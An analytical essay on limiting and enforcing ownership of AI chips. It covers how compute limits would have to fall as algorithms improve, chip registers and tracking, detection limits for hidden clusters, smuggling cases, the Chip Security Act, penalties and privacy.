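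The IAEA defends its figures by saying they allow for unavoidable processing losses. It also has practical reasons to keep them. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring, and lower figures would require more intensive inspections at many of them, which member states would have to pay for. At the largest plants, inspectors already struggle to measure material accurately enough to notice the loss of one significant quantity.

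The physics behind these figures doesn't change, so a number that was too high in 1980 is about as far off today. By contrast, at g = 3, a compute limit left unchanged for ten years would become 59,000 times too loose. Inspectors would have a similar reason to resist lowering it, because smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Why lowering a limit is harder than raising one

When the United States raised its limits on computer exports in the 1990s, owners didn't have to give anything up, and computer makers lobbied for the increases. A reduction in an ownership limit would have determined opponents. If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, an owner with 16 H100s would have to give up about $250,000 worth of hardware at MIRI's 2025 prices. The owner would have bought those chips lawfully and would violate the new limit without doing anything new. Limits on precursor chemicals mostly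 avoid this problem because buyers soon use up what they have.

Governments have sometimes accepted limits below what they already owned. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Private owners of AI chips would have much less say over a limit than these governments, which owned the weapons and negotiated the treaties themselves.

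Owners need notice of a new limit so they have time to sell or move their chips, but the notice adds to the delay. Another 120 days would make the limit 1.4 times looser at g = 3 and 2.1 times looser at g = 10. Owners could also use the time to hide hardware. To limit both problems, a government could require owners to register their chips and stop buying more on the first day, then give them 120 days to get rid of the excess. It should let them sell only to licensed buyers, because the chips could otherwise end up in other small clusters that nobody monitors.

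**Exempting existing holdings** would avoid most of the conflict. The United States did this in 1986, when it banned civilians from owning newly made machine guns but let them keep those already registered. But exempted chips would become more useful for training every year as algorithms improved, and people might stock up if they heard about the exemption in advance. It would be safer to exempt only chips bought before the announcement, monitor them, and end the exemption after a few years. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, so many owners would be replacing them by then.

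**Buy-backs.** A government could remove the hardware sooner by paying for it. Australia bought back about 650,000 newly prohibited firearms in 1996 and 1997. For chips, the cost would depend on how many owners were close to the limit, which nobody knows. If 10,000 owners each had to give up eight H100s, the buy-back would cost $2.5 billion at MIRI's prices. Chips lose value quickly, so paying the original price would be generous, and speculators might buy used chips to sell to the government. Paying the market price would prevent this but leave the first owners with a loss. The government would also have to keep the chips from returning to the market. Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction.

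If a lowered limit forced American owners to give up chips, they might have a constitutional right to compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay raisin growers if it makes them hand over part of their crop. But American courts have often rejected such claims when a law bans a product as dangerous, so chip owners couldn't count on winning. MIRI's approach might cost the government less, because owners would keep title to their chips.

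A limit that fell every year would raise these problems every year. A very low initial limit would disrupt more owners when it took effect, but the government could then go longer without lowering it. At g = 3, a limit that started nine times lower than necessary would need no reduction for two years.

### Slowing the research instead

If algorithms improved more slowly, the limit would need fewer reductions and delays in revising it would do less harm. If g were 2 instead of 10, algorithms would improve by a factor of 2.8 during an 18-month delay, instead of 32. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to monitor controlled activities and make them available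 for review.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think hardware limits can last unless research is restricted too. They worry that steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and that a sudden advance might give officials little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer design cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. Researchers could also develop a different kind of AI that needs far less computation than current models.

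They think enforcement is feasible because relatively few people can do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else, as an international centre did for former Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

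Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but describes several ways these restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might not let foreign inspectors into secret programmes. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so counting human experts is becoming a less reliable way to tell who can make progress.

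Forethought questions how necessary the restrictions are, since a firm cap on compute would itself slow the discovery of methods that help mainly in large training runs. It also argues that a ban would struggle while compute kept growing. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, for example, then with the compute developers use today, even a badly built one would beat the older design so clearly that someone would notice. The evidence is weaker for post-training, because nobody has measured well how the gains depend on scale.

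A government that accepted this argument could begin with a cap on compute and restrict research only if efficiency kept improving too quickly. That would spare researchers a ban that might prove unnecessary. But Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a government that restricted research only after a major discovery might be unable to undo it.

Research bans also raise questions about free speech. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about nuclear weapons, but it dropped the case, so whether the rule is constitutional remains unsettled. Restrictions on AI research would affect a much larger field, and the overlap between specialised and general AI would make it hard to define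 what is banned.

A ban could also make the limit harder to revise. Outside researchers estimate algorithmic progress largely from published models and papers. If developers stopped publishing, officials would have less evidence of how far the limit needed to fall. Reports on controlled research would provide some of this evidence, but they would not cover anyone breaking the rules.

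## How could a limit be enforced, and how low can it go?

Governments could probably track nearly all new AI chips, because only a few companies can make them. Finding undeclared chips that people already own is much harder. Based on public evidence, the smallest undeclared cluster that authorities can reliably find (the detection limit) seems to be about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times MIRI's proposed limit of 16.

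Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: supervising the chips in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding hidden chips. They argue that the first two remain possible at low limits, though more expensive, because inspectors already know about these chips. If all other supervision failed, inspectors could still have a monitored site's electricity cut off. The search for hidden chips has no such fallback and is the first job to fail as the limit falls.

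### From factory to scrap

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets out most of the records needed to enforce a limit. It places duties on governments, which would have to use national laws to impose them on manufacturers and owners.

| Stage | What the draft requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Monitoring of processor and memory production, testing, packaging and assembly | Until the chips reach a declared facility |
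| First register | Location, type and number of chips, how they are linked, and serial numbers where available | Within 120 days of the agreement's start |
| Updates | A corrected register | At least every 90 days |
| Sale or move | Notice to the technical body, which must approve the transfer | At least 14 days before |
| Inspection | Physical access to declared sites | For example, within 12 hours of an international airport |
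| Scrap | Supervised destruction and a certificate | The chip counts as working until then |

A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for close supervision of factories. It allowed inspections for 13 years, and inspectors at some factory gates could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them.

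Chips are easier to account for than chemicals or nuclear material because inspectors can count them exactly. At any time,

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips in transit − chips destroyed.

Suppose manufacturers have made 100,000 chips of one model. If owners have registered 96,000, another 2,500 are on their way to buyers and the authorities have certified the destruction of 500, then 1,000 are missing. The authorities could identify the missing chips by serial number and use the last transfer notice for each to find out who had it. The draft is strict about scrap because an owner who could write off a chip as broken without a witness could remove it from the register and keep it. It would also bar owners from selling salvaged parts without permission.

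The 90-day updates would be too slow to catch a forbidden training run by themselves. A thousand H100s need only 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the total that MIRI would prohibit, so an owner who didn't give the 14-day notice could move the chips off-site, finish the run and return them before the next update. Cameras or frequent inspections would have to cover the time between updates.

The draft's register also covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and governments need make only "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales of smaller amounts. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have registered the large clusters, but this gap would matter more for an ownership limit. To limit each owner's total, a government would need sellers to report every data-centre chip, much as American pharmacies enter each cold-medicine sale in a shared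 log.

### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. An inspectorate could station people at all of these sites.

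Precursor chemicals are much more scattered. In the EU alone, about 4,000 businesses hold a licence or registration for them. A drug producer who loses one supplier can often find another, or a chemist who will make a substitute. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which came from only nine factories, were an exception. A chip factory is harder to replace than a chemical supplier, and Barnett notes that new methods of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

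The main complication is China, whose growing chip industry already makes some notable AI chips. Monitoring TSMC and its suppliers would cover a falling share of the world's production unless China took part. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them infeasible for leading AI chips, and expect that even in the future a factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

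Tracking production would also work less well for gaming cards. Inspectors can recognise a data-centre chip by its large high-bandwidth memory, but gaming cards generally use a cheaper type of memory, and makers sell them in far larger numbers through ordinary shops. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis.

Old chips have passed through dealers, leasing companies and second-hand markets that didn't have to keep a common record. Smuggled chips may have no useful records. Barnett adds that governments could make the problem worse by stockpiling chips if they expect a future ban. New chips will soon far outnumber the old ones, but the risk still depends on the absolute number of untraced chips.

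Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a search that finds only large buildings could miss a large operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A government that starts tracking today would still have to search once for the chips already sold.

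### How small a cluster can authorities find?

Researchers can trace most existing chips to an owner. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and attributed 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were about as fast as H100s, they could form 100 clusters of 10,000 or 62,500 clusters of 16.

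Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for about 3 million chips, only 15 per cent of the total. It aimed to document the biggest sites from public sources, so a government with access to company records could do much better. But small sites are harder to find, because they leave fewer permits and invoices and have fewer employees who might report them.

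Physical searches rely mainly on cooling and electricity. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of three sizes of cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Can a satellite pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | With great difficulty |
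| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre shipping container | No |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A cluster of 100 would stand out less, because 43 per cent of all American commercial buildings have the same kind of outdoor equipment.

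Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and paper mills. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 MW. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators could visit every data centre above 10 MW. At 0.1 MW, they would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power.

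The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it comes from a single public study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW and missed every one below, but the test included only four smaller facilities, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't show that it is impossible below that. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

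Their other caveats mostly point the opposite way. Their estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They also leave out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which may stop an inspector long before technical limits do, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable working figure for unhidden sites, but optimistic for a search inside a hostile country.

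MIRI's expectations are similar, but they are based on judgement, not a second test. Both sets of estimates are for searches conducted from outside the country. Inside its own borders, a government can demand sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

### Smuggling cases

American export controls provide some evidence of how many chips can get past existing rules. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of restricted servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At MIRI's 2025 price, $300 million would buy about 9,600 H100s, which is close to the size of cluster that a satellite search might find.

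In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 of NVIDIA's B300 servers. They described a senior manager at NVIDIA as the scheme's central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, the total would be about 2,400 H100-equivalents, or nearly 150 times MIRI's limit. In an even larger case in March, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency.

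These are allegations, and they don't reveal what share of smuggling the authorities detect. But they show that a single scheme can involve thousands of chips and that someone inside the supply chain may take part, so a register that relied on manufacturers' and dealers' own reports would need independent checks.

Chips can also be resold or leased after a lawful first sale. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). In such cases, a record of only the first buyer would soon be out of date. Transfer notices would have to cover leases as well as sales, since a lease can change who controls a chip without changing who owns it.

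### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The draft allows several methods, including inspections, statements by the companies involved, and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

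The signal method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Timing its answers to several servers narrows the area. The chip must also keep secret the digital key that proves its identity, or another device could answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this kind of check as less intrusive than an inspection, because it can reveal a chip's general location without anyone entering the building. But the signal method probably requires better security than current chips have, while inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

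The industry disputes whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's own representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. NVIDIA hadn't put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Some of the bill's supporters also have an interest in the outcome. Sputnik reported that three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location technology.

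The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow and that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound. The department could still make its audits unpredictable.

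By early December the bill had a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence package. Newsroom America had listed it in November among three chip-security bills that senators might attach. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. The next day, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills and that the text could be released within days. The main bill would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three, but this can't be confirmed until the final text is released.

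Even if it passes, the act would do little to enforce an ownership limit inside the United States. The committee's version applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It would create no register of American owners, and a signal showing that a chip is in Texas doesn't show how many others its owner has. The act could still make a later limit cheaper to enforce, because manufacturers would already have developed the technology for locating chips.

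### Penalties, false accusations and privacy

The less likely a violation is to be found, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If a hidden cluster is worth $10 million to its owner and the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, a fine would need to exceed $100 million to deter the owner. Few small companies could pay that, so fines alone won't make up for weak detection. Confiscation and prison sentences would deter some of these owners, but a low limit would also catch people who had miscounted their chips or hadn't heard that the limit had been lowered. It would be fairer to reserve criminal penalties for owners who knowingly hide chips, and to give the others a short period to register or sell.

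If a government breaks an international agreement, MIRI's draft would have the other members start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and they could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should follow detection. A false accusation between nuclear powers could be far more dangerous than a wrongful fine.

Searching for small clusters would produce many false accusations. Suppose 20,000 sites draw more than 0.1 MW and ten of them hide clusters. A test that detects 90 per cent of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites would find nine violations and flag about 200 innocent owners. If investigators applied the same test to two million businesses, they would flag about 20,000 innocent ones to find the same nine violations. When power meter or satellite data flag a site, investigators should therefore check the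 register and sales records before sending inspectors.

Mistakes in the register could also make innocent owners look guilty. A university that sold 20 chips to a dealer would still appear to own them if the dealer never reported the purchase. Transfer notices protect the seller, provided the authorities issue a receipt.

The loss of privacy depends heavily on how low the limit is. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the register would list large companies and public institutions whose data centres are mostly well known already. At 16, it would also list small firms and laboratories, and enforcing the limit might require the electricity records of ordinary businesses. Barnett mentions that internet providers could look for data transfers that suggest training spread across several sites, which would extend the monitoring to people who own no AI chips. The register would also be valuable to thieves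 and foreign spies because it would record where the chips are.

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They answer that superintelligence built without any agreement might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. To reduce the risk of abuse under an agreement, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use those powers, and international control. Their argument about superintelligence is persuasive only to someone who expects it fairly soon. A government with a more modest aim, such as keeping track of large models, would need another justification for the surveillance.

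### When a safe limit becomes too low to enforce

A workable limit must be at least as high as the detection limit and no higher than the safe limit, which is the largest cluster that can't train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. The American export study of 1995 used a similar pair of bounds. Two of the proposed limits reach the detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path* sets its prohibition at about 10,100, and *Keep the Future Human* caps how fast an AI may run at about 101,000. Both plans also have lower thresholds, which are too low. The threshold of 101 in *A Narrow Path* is about a hundredth of the detection limit, and the threshold of 1,011 in *Keep the Future Human* is about a tenth.

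The more compute a dangerous model needs, the longer the safe limit stays above the detection limit. The next table shows when the safe limit would drop below three possible detection limits. It uses MIRI's standard that a dangerous run should take two years on the largest permitted cluster, and assumes that chips run at half their 8-bit speed and that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3).

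| Compute for a dangerous run today | Safe limit today | Below 10,000 | Below 1,000 | Below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | Already | Already | Already |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 H100s | Already | Already | In 5 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 H100s | Already | In 5 months | In 2.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 H100s | In 5 months | In 2.5 years | In 4.6 years |

With today's public methods, a government could find every cluster that breaks a safe limit only if a dangerous model needs about 10^27 FLOP, and even then only for a few months. The times in the bottom row shrink to about two months, 1.2 years and 2.2 years at g = 10, and grow to eight months, four years and 7.3 years at g = 2. Making detection ten times more sensitive would add about two years at g = 3 but only one at g = 10.

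If MIRI is right to worry about training runs of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster small enough to hide could already do one. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could finish such a run in 12 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could finish it in 28 hours.

Better chips would also raise the amount of computing power that could go undetected, because satellites and power meters detect a site's heat or electricity use, whatever its computing speed. In NVIDIA's site design, 10 MW is enough for 4,000 Rubin chips, which equal 16,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 35,000 by their highest TPP. Effective tracking of new chips would prevent this increase by leaving hidden clusters with old hardware. Those clusters would also shrink as chips failed, but at g = 3, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to stop the rest from training better models.

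The detection limit also applies to each site separately. If developers can train one model across several sites, ten hidden clusters of 5,000 chips might do the work of one large cluster that authorities would have found.

An ownership limit would still have some effect if it were set below the smallest cluster that regulators can reliably detect. Most companies and universities would register, because they have auditors, insurers and staff who might report them. That may be enough for a rule against concentrated ownership, since the largest owners are the easiest to detect. It is much less reassuring for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a single hidden cluster could cause one.

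Governments have sometimes limited a ban to what they could verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. A limit on compute could similarly start at 10,000 H100-equivalents and fall as registers and searches improved. Anyone who thinks 1,000 chips are already dangerous would have to rely on tracking, informants and restrictions on research to cover clusters between that size and the limit.
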